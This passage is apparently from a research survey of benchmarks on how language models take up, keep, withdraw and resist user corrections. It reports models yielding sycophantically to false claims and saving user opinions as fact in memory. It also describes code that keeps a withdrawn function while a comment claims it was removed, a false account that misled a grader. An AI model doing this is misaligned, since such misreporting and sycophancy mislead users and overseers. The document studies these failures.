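A model also usually rewrites its whole reply to fix one part, and can spoil something that was right. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) proposes that the user edit the faulty passage directly, after which the model continues from the corrected text. In the Osei email, the user would change "Mr" to "Dr" in the draft, so the context would contain no wrong version for the model to copy. The paper separately scores whether the model keeps correct content, takes up the feedback, and fixes errors the user didn't mention.

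### Repairs that are later undone

A successful repair can also be temporary. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested whether agents could reverse mistakes made while using software, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. Twelve models continued from copies of 129 sessions, taken just after such a mistake. In this benchmark, a correction is the agent's own repair of the mistake, not a message from a user.

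The models reversed the mistake in about 2% of runs, whether they had no help, were told that an earlier action was wrong, or were told exactly which one it was. With a repair plan, they reversed it in 11% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did much better, at 21% without help and 43% with a plan. All these rates count some runs in which the mistake could not have been reversed with the available tools.

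Dokme and colleagues then looked at the runs with a repair plan in three test environments and counted those in which a later action undid the repair.

| Environment | Runs that repaired the mistake | Later undid the repair |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (scripted requests to use software tools) | 84 | 13 |
| τ²-bench (a simulated customer) | 58 | 4 |
| AppWorld (personal apps) | 26 | 1 |

Altogether, 18 of 168 repairs (11%) did not last. In a separate experiment, the test software made the repair itself, and models still undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. Difficulty in finding the repair therefore can't fully explain why some repairs don't last.

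An 11% loss is more worrying than it may look, because a repair in software lasts by default. Once the agent has turned roaming off, it stays off until some action turns it on again. By contrast, the model has to write the title "Dr Osei" correctly in every new draft. However, most of the models in SecondChance were open-weight, and most runs continued from another model's work, so the figure may be lower for a strong model continuing its own session.

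Software projects are another setting in which a new fix can undo an old one. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) covers 61 coding tasks that each develop over several stages, and it keeps running the checks from earlier stages after the agent has moved on. The user's messages either ask for something new or point out that the agent hasn't met an earlier requirement. Among the 12 models tested, final success did not show how much correction a model had needed. A user would prefer an agent that delivers a working program after one request to an agent that delivers the same program after five complaints.

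### Corrections across sessions

All the tests so far take place within one session, where the correction is usually still in the context. A new session starts without the correction. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* shows how complete the loss can be.

In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), researchers objected to harmful replies from four models that rarely refused requests. In all 6,377 cases, the model acknowledged the harm and agreed with the criticism. The researchers then sent the original prompts in new sessions, on the same day and a week later. The models answered at least 99% of them without refusing, as they had at the start.

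For a correction to last across sessions, the application has to save it and put it back into the context, so a test of this measures the memory system and the model together. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) found that a memory designed for user preferences raised task success over repeated sessions and reduced users' effort. But a memory system might not save the correction, might not retrieve it at the right time, or might keep an outdated version.

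Outdated notes are hard to fix within a conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that save users' claims in notes and rely on them later. Taking a claim back in conversation worked less well than telling the agent to edit its notes. Two turns of editing reduced failures in later chats from 35.3% to 29.9% for one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% for another, even though about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes.

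An agent that saves a lesson may not benefit from it every time. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents wrote down lessons from their own mistakes and then attempted the same tasks three more times. Of 185 past mistakes, the share they avoided on all three attempts rose from 9.7% without the lessons to 18.9% with them, so agents still failed at least once in about four out of five cases.

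### Saved corrections in new tasks

*TellOnce* provides the most detailed evidence on whether a saved correction changes later work. Zhou and colleagues began with about two months of one person's sessions with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction from the user. In a typical correction, the user told the agent to delete its debugging files before finishing.

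They turned 19 of the cases into new tasks with 29 checks and removed the relevant preference from each task's instructions. The other 123 cases supplied the memories and rules. Six models then attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Up to five notes retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
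| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks during the work | 70.1% |

Having the rules helped, but some agents acknowledged a rule or repeated it in their plans and then didn't follow it. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Picking out the relevant rules made no real difference, changing the result by one percentage point, or about two of the 174 results in each row. Checking added 16 points, but that version also stated more precisely when each rule applied and what counted as following it, so the checks may not account for the whole gain.

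These percentages describe one user's preferences. They also include checks that agents would have passed anyway, as the 31.6% in the first row shows.

Zhou and colleagues built a system, also named TellOnce, that saves corrections as rules and checks them during later work. It first has to decide whether a correction should last. "Be detailed this time" should affect only the current task, while "from now on, be more detailed" should change the saved rule. In a test with 192 instructions, the system saved 113 of the 120 meant to last and none of the 48 meant for one task. It also held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they should apply.

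Zhou and colleagues tested the full system with simulated users, who corrected agents during a set of learning tasks. They then froze the memory and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from the ClawArena benchmark, in which agents answer questions about a changing collection of files, and from MemoryArena, in which they plan group trips. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences, averaged over three simulated users.

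| Model and task | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, files | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, files | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |

PGMem, another memory system, was the strongest competitor. TellOnce had clearly lower violation rates than PGMem in three of the four rows. In the last row, the three-point difference was smaller than the variation between simulated users.

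Most of the improvement over Mem0 came from saving corrections as well-written rules. Checking the work added almost nothing on the travel tasks. On the file tasks, it reduced violations by another 15 to 16 points, but Sol still broke a preference on 39.2% of questions. Being better at the task did not help much with following preferences. With TellOnce, Sol got 91.7% of the travel questions right and Luna got 56.3%, yet they broke preferences about equally often.

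The benefit of checking may be overstated, because GPT-6 Luna both ran TellOnce's checks and judged the final results. As the judge, it was not shown the checks or told which system had produced a reply. But if GPT-6 Luna consistently misread a preference, TellOnce would revise the agent's work to fit that misreading, and the judge would then approve it.

GPT-6 Luna also simulated the users, and its corrections were only partly realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested the simulation method on 790 moments from five real researchers' work. It identified 95.3% of the moments when a researcher had corrected the agent, but its correction expressed the researcher's preference in only 66.8% of them. Real users' corrections may be harder to learn from if those users' preferences are less clear than the written profiles the simulated users followed.

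Feedback about how to complete a task carried over less well than personal preferences. After TellOnce had learned from 60 coding tasks, Luna's first attempts at 49 new ones averaged 38.2 for quality, compared with 36.4 without TellOnce. Sol averaged 38.6 with it and 37.0 without. A request to delete debugging files applies to almost any project, whereas advice on fixing one program may not help much with the next.

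## Does a model stop following an instruction once it is withdrawn?

Small models often keep following a withdrawn instruction, especially when several similar ones are still active. In the few tests of larger models, the models rarely kept following a withdrawn instruction in short conversations.

### Why persistence is not enough

On the Osei email, a model that never drops an instruction would keep the warm tone and "Dr Osei" to the end, but it would also keep the bullets after the user withdrew them at turn 4. It would score 14 out of 14 on persistence, but also 3 out of 3 on relapse. A model that ignored every request would score zero on both.

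Many benchmarks never withdraw an instruction. Xu and colleagues keep every constraint in ComplexIF in force until the end of the conversation, so a model that can't stop following an instruction loses no points. Canaverde and colleagues replace constraints in SEQUOR, but they score replies only on the active ones.

### Revocation inertia

In *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, Zhu (2026) named this failure "revocation inertia" and built a test for it, RELAPSE-Code. The test uses 67 Python tasks from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Each task has three checkers, 201 in total, which test whether the program works, contains the right function and uses only Python's standard library. A separate check looks for the withdrawn item.

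The user describes the task and asks for two, five or eight extra helper functions, with names such as "audit_log". These functions can be empty, so including them takes no programming skill. The user then withdraws the second of these requests. In the delayed version, the withdrawal comes after one or more unrelated messages, such as a request to note the program's running time. The model then writes a single program, and Zhu counts a relapse if the program still defines the withdrawn function.

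The table shows the relapse rates for Qwen3-8B, the small model in the study.

| Helper functions requested | Withdrawn immediately | Withdrawn after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

With eight requests, the model has to include seven nearly identical functions and leave one out, so the steep rise may partly reflect the difficulty of picking out the exception. Two larger models never relapsed, Qwen3-max in 600 runs and Kimi K2.7 Code in 594. If the runs were independent, these results would be compatible with true relapse rates of up to about 0.5%, but the runs reuse the same 67 tasks, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

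Qwen3-8B relapsed in 23.3% of programs written right after the withdrawal, and continuing the conversation for up to eight turns made no detectable difference to that rate. In SEQUOR, by contrast, models gradually stopped following instructions that were still active.

RELAPSE-Code contains only the user's messages, so a model that relapses can't be copying the withdrawn function from its earlier replies. In an ordinary session like the Osei one, the model's earlier drafts could make relapse more likely.

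Some programs still contained the withdrawn function alongside a comment such as "This was removed as per the latest instruction", and such comments misled a human grader. In an audit of 182 programs, the grader and the automatic detector initially disagreed on four, and the grader had missed the function in all four. As with the self-checklists in DriftBench, a model's own account of which rules it followed is poor evidence that it followed them.

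### An external record of the rules

Zhu's remedy, ReBIND, keeps a record of the user's constraints outside the model and marks a constraint as cancelled when the user withdraws it. It then replaces the conversation with a single specification that lists only the constraints in force, so the withdrawn one is not in the model's input. With this specification, Qwen3-8B did not go back to following a withdrawn constraint in any of 2,968 runs.

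Zhu also tested simpler remedies, which left the conversation as it was and added one reminder.

| What the model received | Relapse |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 13.5% |
| An irrelevant reminder of similar length | 14.0% |
| A reminder that the request had been withdrawn | 8.7% |
| A reminder that the function was unnecessary, with an instruction to add no other helpers | 4.7% |
| ReBIND's specification instead of the conversation | 0% |

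The irrelevant reminder made no detectable difference, so the effect depends on the reminder's content. The plain reminder's effect is less certain than it looks in the table, because it was borderline in one of Zhu's statistical tests.

ReBIND used about 1.5 times as many tokens per task. In the experiment with reminders, it also lowered the overall score by 3.4 percentage points, and 6.0% of its replies contained code that the test program couldn't read, compared with 0.2% for the plain conversation. The relapse rate excludes these replies, but ReBIND would still have the lower rate if all of them counted as relapses.

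A checker can provide much of the benefit without rewriting the conversation. In another experiment, Zhu allowed the model up to three attempts at each program. Relapse was 25.0% when the checker wasn't given the withdrawal and 2.5% when it was and could report the violation to the model. Both this approach and ReBIND depend on an accurate record of what the user has withdrawn.

### StateWise's conversations

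*StateWise*, from October 2026, tests whether a model can keep track of the rules itself. Its conversations have four to eight turns and at most three active constraints. A program builds them from three kinds of edit:

- Add introduces a constraint, such as a limit of 100 words.
- Amend changes it, for example to 80 words.
- Revoke withdraws it.

Half of the conversations also include a digression and a return to the task. After each edit, the program updates a list of active constraints and a list of cancelled ones. An amended constraint's old version goes on the cancelled list, and a cancelled constraint becomes active again if the user asks for it. Because the lists show which constraints apply at every turn, checkers can score each reply without a judge.

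StateWise does not count a cancelled constraint if the new one implies it. If a user lowers a limit from 100 words to 80, for example, a 70-word reply meets both limits, but the model is only doing what the user now wants.

### Relapse by chance

A reply can also satisfy a cancelled rule by accident. Suppose the user bans the word "very" and later lifts the ban. The model may then use the word but doesn't have to. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the same tasks without constraints, 94% to 95% of its replies avoided the forbidden word. A model that dropped the ban completely would therefore appear to still follow it about 94% of the time.

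By contrast, only 2% of unconstrained replies satisfied a rule requiring an exact number of bullets, so a reply that still satisfies it after the withdrawal is good evidence of relapse. If a test weighted these two kinds of rule equally, a model with no tendency to keep following withdrawn rules would score about 48% for relapse.

StateWise therefore excludes every type of rule that unconstrained replies satisfy more than 10% of the time:

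relapse at turn t = (cancelled rules the reply still satisfies) / (all cancelled rules), counting only rules with a chance rate of at most 10%

Of the 18 types of rule in the study, this excludes only forbidden words. Subtracting the chance rate instead would keep them in the test but wouldn't help much, because a model that kept following every withdrawn ban would score 100% and one that dropped every ban would score 94%. With forbidden words excluded, StateWise can't detect a model that keeps avoiding a word after the user has allowed it again.

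The chance rates come from replies written without constraints, but replies in the test are often subject to other rules. For instance, a reply limited to 80 words has less room for digits or commas, so it may satisfy a cancelled ban on them by accident more often than the chance rate. Some of the measured relapse could therefore still be accidental.

### Training for persistence

The untrained Llama 3.1 8B followed fewer of the active rules as a conversation went on, but the rate at which it relapsed into following cancelled rules showed no such trend. That rate averaged about 11% on turns after an edit and stayed between 9% and 13%. The two failures are therefore not part of one gradual decline.

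Asking the untrained model to write out the current rules before each answer made both problems worse, lowering persistence by 21 percentage points and raising relapse by 5. The list it wrote was exactly right only 0.3% of the time.

The researchers then trained the model in several ways and tested two versions of an external record. The table gives results on 300 conversations, in which 6 of the 18 types of rule had not appeared in training.

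| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Trained on single prompts with constraints | 84.7% | 16.4% |
| Self-trained on conversations with edits | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| Self-trained, then preference training on active rules only | 88.1% | 28.4% |
| Self-trained, then preference training mostly on cancelled rules (the full StateWise method) | 83.4% | 9.4% |
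| Untrained, with an exact list of active rules | 87.7% | 14.8% |
| Untrained, with that list and the cancelled rules under "do not follow" | 87.1% | 38.0% |

In self-training, the model generated its own lists of rules and replies. The researchers then trained it only on the turns where the list was right and the reply followed every active rule and no cancelled one. Relapse still nearly doubled. This training never penalized the model for following a cancelled rule.

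Preference training supplies that signal by pairing a better reply with a worse one. The worse reply followed a cancelled rule in 663 of the pairs and broke an active rule in another 284. A short run of this training cut relapse from 24.6% to 9.4%, below the untrained model's 13.0%. Training with the labels swapped on half the pairs barely changed relapse, so the improvement came from the preferences and not from extra training.

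Training only on pairs about active rules raised both persistence and relapse. On conversations with only familiar types of rule, the resulting model reached 97.9% persistence and 30.8% relapse. It would have ranked first among the trained models on a benchmark without withdrawals.

However, persistence can improve with little or no increase in relapse. An exact list of active rules raised persistence by about eight points and relapse by less than two. Self-training Qwen2.5-7B raised its persistence from 73.1% to 83.0%, while relapse stayed about the same (23.0% before, 22.0% after). Preference training then lowered its relapse to 14.4%.

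Llama may also relapse more after self-training partly because its default style changed. In many of the relapses, it avoided commas or digits, or wrote a fixed number of sentences or paragraphs. If training made the model write this way without being asked, it would satisfy cancelled rules by accident more often. The chance rates come from the model before self-training, so they would not show such a change.

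### The cost to other instruction tests

The full method made Llama worse at ordinary instruction following. Its IFEval score fell from 72.5% to 66.0%, and its accuracy at the third turn of Multi-IF fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Most of the drop came from self-training, after which the scores were 66.7% and 35.1%. Preference training against relapse seems to lower the scores only slightly by itself.

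Averaging the weights of the untrained and fully trained models recovered most of the loss. The averaged model scored 70.6% on IFEval, 40.7% at the third turn of Multi-IF and 88.5% on persistence. But its relapse rose to 15.2%, so the improvement on withdrawn instructions disappeared.

Even the full method got every turn right in only 37.0% of the 300 conversations, compared with 29.0% for the untrained model. Real conversations could be harder, because a program wrote the test conversations from templates. All the rules concern wording or formatting that a checker can verify, so the results don't show, for example, whether a model would stop being warm when asked.

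### The "do not follow" list

Listing cancelled rules under the heading "do not follow" produced the highest relapse rate in the table, 38.0%. The researchers think this happened because naming a cancelled rule makes a small model more likely to follow it, even when the prompt says not to.

Other studies support this in part. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that telling a model not to mention something could make it more likely to do so, particularly after a long distracting text. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts, such as one asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The instruction made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of the prompts where the model failed, and in 13% of those where it succeeded. In most of the failures, the instruction was just too weak to stop the model from using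 the word.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison because it tests outdated information instead of forbidden words. In its conversations, a user changes a preference several times and later mentions an old one as something from the past. The share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that gave an old preference rose from 14.8% to 36.7% when that mention was closer to the final question. GPT-4o never gave an old preference in either version.

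But naming a cancelled rule can also help. Zhu's reminders named the withdrawn function and reduced relapse, also in an 8B model. One difference is that Zhu added a single sentence about one request, while StateWise repeated the full list of cancelled rules before every user message. A small model may confuse that list with the list of active rules next to it. Leaving cancelled rules out of the record is safer for small models.

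### Frontier models

There is much less evidence about withdrawals in frontier models. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) reports a small test of seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in five scenarios where the user changed or withdrew a rule. Only one of the 35 replies followed the old rule.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because one case in 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, which is higher than the untrained Llama model's average in StateWise. The test may also have been easy. In RELAPSE-Code, even the 8B model relapsed only about 1% of the time when the user had asked for just two helper functions.

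Zhu and Yuan also gave the models an external record that still listed the old rule as active, and 26 of the 35 replies then followed that rule. In one case, the user had changed the required last word from "END" to "DONE", and the reply ended in "END". With a corrected record, no reply followed the old rule. The errors here came more from following a wrong record over the user's own message than from failing to drop an instruction. A system like ReBIND could therefore cause the problem it is meant to solve if it missed a withdrawal. Similarly, Shen, Toyoda and Leung found in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) that agents acted on a revoked policy in more than 40% of trials when their memory system returned it alongside its replacement without marking it as revoked.

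Frontier models can still lose track of what is current after many changes. Guo and colleagues gave them warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's 22 unsuccessful replies hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly.

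With those logs, a model has to follow a long chain of updates, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. On simpler purchasing and scheduling problems with revised constraints, four reasoning models each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The rest were invalid or incomplete replies or technical failures. Withdrawing one request for bullet points is much more like these simpler problems.

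## What if a correction is wrong or applied in the wrong place?

A model that keeps every correction will also keep the mistaken ones. In the question-answering part of RefuteBench, Yan and colleagues gave models false corrections. For example, a user says that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, then asks which currency his country uses. The model scores only if its answer fits the false claim. GPT-3.5 accepted most corrections to emails but only 6.5% of these false claims. Yan and colleagues call models that resist in this way "stubborn".

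Scoring the task like this can be defended, because a user may be writing fiction, setting a puzzle or reporting news from after the model's training, and a model that can't reason from a new premise is less useful. But a flat statement that DiCaprio is Syrian looks like a mistake, and a model that adopts it may mislead the user about a real person. A careful reply could point out the conflict and then answer from the user's premise. RefuteBench would count that reply as applying the correction, because it only checks whether the expected answer appears.

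He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, avoid the ambiguity by deciding in advance what counts as a premise. The model should follow a supplied passage even if it is false, but ignore a user's unsupported claim. When the passage supported one wrong answer and the user insisted on another, an unmodified model followed the passage in 44.0% of cases and the user in 22.5%. This rule makes scoring clear, but real users also set premises in a single sentence, without a supporting passage.

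### Preferences and facts

The user has the final say on whether an email should contain bullets, so the model has no reason to resist a correction about them. On a question of fact, the user's word is only evidence, and its weight depends on what the user is likely to know. The model should accept a correction to "Dr Osei" because the user probably knows Osei and the model doesn't. If an earlier message included a letter signed "Ms Osei", the model could use "Dr" and mention the discrepancy. The user has no such advantage in arithmetic, so the model shouldn't accept a claim that 7 × 8 is 54.

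*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores these cases under separate rules. In its running example, a user claims that a colleague missed a deadline deliberately. The model should keep its view if the user writes "I need you to take my side", but change it if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits doing so. Another rule leaves personal decisions to the user, such as whether to send a complaint.

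In five-turn conversations, eight recent models gave in to mere insistence in an average of 33% of the 390 scenarios about sycophancy, which means siding with the user at the expense of accuracy. The judge never found a model refusing to update on good evidence. A system prompt that put accuracy first cut the 33% to 5%, and the judge still found no refusals to update. However, updating may be easy when the evidence is as clear as a verified admission.

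Training or steering a model to resist unsupported pressure can also make it less likely to accept genuine evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports this effect for several methods that did make models less likely to yield to such pressure.

### Doubts about a mathematical answer

To compare right and wrong first answers directly, a test needs questions with known solutions. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, used 2,511 mathematics questions that have an answer and 2,600 that don't, for example because a necessary number is missing. They studied repair, the process by which people in a conversation sort out errors and misunderstandings. After each model's first answer, the user sent one of three messages:

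- "Are you sure?"
- The same question, naming the model's answer.
- "Shouldn't it be 36?", which was wrong for every question.

The table shows what happened on the solvable questions. The ranges cover the different follow-up messages.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
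| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled 70B version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% |

GPT-4o was hard to mislead and also hard to correct. DeepSeek fixed most of its errors but abandoned many right answers. Because 95% of its first answers were right, it lost more right answers than it gained, and the rates in the table imply that its accuracy fell to about 62%. (An appendix to the paper gives 37%, which doesn't follow from those rates.) The correction rates are less certain than the others because the models made few mistakes on these questions. Claude's are based on only about 50 wrong answers.

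The correct response to the unsolvable questions is to say that they have no answer. DeepSeek did this 18% of the time at first and 54% of the time after a follow-up, while GPT-4o stayed at about 40%. DeepSeek's tendency to change its answers after a follow-up improved its results on these questions but worsened them on solvable ones.

Claude's resistance also depended on whether the question was solvable. It kept 98% of its right answers on solvable questions, but when the user suggested 36 as the answer to unsolvable ones, it gave that answer to 1,127 of them (43%). A model may resist a wrong correction only when it has a firm answer of its own.

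Newer models also differ widely. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student shows the model a correct solution to an engineering problem and says that it is wrong. Proprietary models rejected the correct solution in 12.4% of cases overall on problems they had already solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often (25.5%) and Gemini 4 Argon least often (1.6%).

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that even a challenge with no information in it can help a model correct itself if the model has enough space to write out its reasoning before it answers.

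### Repeated pressure

A user who keeps objecting gives the model more chances to change its answer. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tests models by sending the same short message nine times after a multiple-choice question, without adding evidence. The table shows two older models' accuracy on mathematics questions at the first turn and at the worst later turn.

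| Repeated message | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

Picking the worst turn slightly exaggerates the drops in accuracy. But Gemini's accuracy moved by at most 2.8 points when the researchers repeated the question instead of challenging its answer, so most of the decline came from the challenges.

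On a much harder test, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by about two points from a start of 10%. The researchers' model of answer changes shows how this can happen. Let *l* be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and *g* the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If both stay constant, accuracy settles at

long-run accuracy = g / (l + g)

With *l* = 10% and *g* = 5%, for example, accuracy approaches 33% wherever it starts. Two models that respond to challenges in the same way can therefore move in opposite directions, with one falling from 80% and the other rising from 10%. A rise in accuracy under pressure doesn't prove good judgement, because random switching can also improve a very low score.

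Real users usually argue instead of repeating one sentence. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who holds a false belief, never concedes and has to offer a new argument at every turn. The conversation ends after 25 turns, or earlier if the model collapses, meaning it states the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. Half of the 200 opening questions rest on a factual error, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and half on a stereotype. The table shows the share of conversations that had collapsed by turns 5 and 25.

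| Model | Factual errors, turn 5 | Factual errors, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

A five-turn test would have missed many of these failures. The factual figures also include 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model didn't give the correct position even at the start, so it lacked the knowledge rather than abandoning a correct answer.

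The totals include all past collapses and can never fall, so their rise doesn't show that models weaken steadily. On factual errors, 58 conversations were still going after turn 5, and Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed in 20 of them within the next five turns. It collapsed in only two of the 28 still going after turn 20. It was probably more certain about the questions that remained.

The rates also depend on whether the user is simulated or scripted. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed in 50% of conversations with the full simulated user, but in only 20% with fixed scripts. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, judged the replies and was also one of the tested models, so its own score may be biased. A human agreed with its judgments on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

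Models that gave in often still had the correct answer in their reasoning. When DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on a factual question, its written reasoning still contained the correct position 83% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 50%, counting only collapses with visible reasoning. As in DriftBench, having the right information in the context did not ensure that the model used it.

How a user disagrees can change which model gives in more. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested how models respond to pushback on moral judgements, and subtracted the changes that happened without any pushback. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but 4.7 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points.

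### False claims saved to memory

If an agent saves a mistaken claim, the mistake can outlast the conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* tested this with 1,600 tasks, 16 models and two agent programs. The user makes a questionable claim during a five-turn chat. The agent then answers three questions in a new session, where it can see only the notes it chose to save. In one task, the user says that people should never throw belongings away and should catalogue everything instead. The agent saved this as the user's preferred method and later recommended it in a decluttering guide for the user's client.

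Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The second figure is above zero because an agent can reach the same view without a saved note. The gap was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task, a comparison that accounts for the possibility that agents save more claims on tasks where they would have agreed anyway.

Saving can also make a claim look more reliable than it was. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by stating an opinion as fact. In 25.0%, the note left out that the claim came from the user, so later sessions would have no record of its source.

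Newer models failed less often. In one of the agent programs, the average failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But a saved claim still raised failures from 16.8% to 40.8% among the latest models from four developers. A strong instruction not to save such claims reduced failures from about 36% to 30% in the one model tested with it.

### True memories in unrelated tasks

A correct correction can still do harm if an agent applies it in the wrong place. The decluttering user is entitled to keep everything at home, but an agent shouldn't base its advice for a client on that preference. TellOnce tests whether agents apply saved preferences to new work, but an agent also needs to know when not to apply them.

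*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of memories about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some of the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 200, the memories included beliefs or traits that should not affect the answer. In a further 100, the model needed a memory to answer well, so it could not succeed on the entire benchmark by ignoring every memory. The table shows failure rates.

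| Model | Used an unrelated memory | Deferred to a stored belief or trait | Missed a useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are much higher than we should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. In the first two columns, they also counted a case as failed if any of three replies was bad. The differences between columns are more informative. GPT-4o rarely used unrelated memories, but it also missed more than half of the useful ones, so its low rate is partly due to not using memory at all.

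Filtering the memories led to the same trade-off. When the researchers passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, the use of unrelated memories fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

### Scoring right and wrong corrections

A test of corrections therefore has to record whether the correction was right as well as what the model did with it.

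| | Model accepts | Model resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Correction is right** | Success: the change should last wherever it applies | Stubbornness: the user has to keep correcting the same error |
| **Correction is wrong** | Sycophancy: the new error can spread to later replies | Success: the model should explain why it disagrees |

Preferences belong in the top row because the user decides what is right. Premises belong there too, for as long as the user wants to reason from them.

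Persistence treats both cells on the left as successes and both on the right as failures. If *q* is the share of corrections that are right, then

overall acceptance = q × (share of right corrections accepted) + (1 − q) × (share of wrong corrections accepted)

Suppose a test scores models by the share of corrections they accept, and half the corrections are right. A model that accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones scores 50%, the same as a model that can't tell them apart and accepts half of each. A model that accepts everything scores 100%.

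Testing only one kind of correction isn't enough. RefuteBench's question task and SPINE both use false claims, but RefuteBench rewards a model for accepting them and SPINE rewards it for rejecting them. A model that accepted everything the user said would get full marks on RefuteBench's task and the lowest possible score on SPINE. A model that never changed its answer would do well on SPINE, even though it would also reject every valid correction.

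Which model is better depends on both rates and on how often its first answers are wrong. In the mathematics study, asking "Are you sure?" led DeepSeek to abandon about 43% of its right answers and fix roughly two thirds of its wrong ones, while GPT-4o changed little in either direction. At those rates, DeepSeek ends up with more right answers than GPT-4o only if fewer than about 58% of first answers are right. A user with easy questions would therefore be better off with GPT-4o, though DeepSeek might be preferable for very hard ones.

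## Can tone be measured, and does a requested tone hold?

Testers can measure tone well enough to detect large changes, but different methods can give conflicting results about which reply is warmer and even about which model has changed. In text conversations of about 100 turns, a requested character or tone usually fades towards the model's default manner. Most of this evidence comes from fictional characters and strong tones such as sarcasm, so it isn't known how long the tone lasts after an ordinary request for a warm email.

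### Disagreement, content and biased judges

Two people can count the same number of words in an email but may disagree on whether it is warm. Canaverde and colleagues removed such subjective constraints from SEQUOR. People may also disagree on whether a text is formal or casual. For *CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of conversations in which users ask for changes of tone, three annotators rated a shared sample on seven criteria. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.96 for whether each conversation was coherent and 0.76, the lowest of the seven, for whether the labels marked the changes of tone correctly.

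The words that convey a tone also depend on the content. A warm letter of condolence and a warm birthday message share few words, so a program that looks for cheerful vocabulary would mark the letter as cold. Topics change during a session, so measured tone can change even if the model's manner stays the same.

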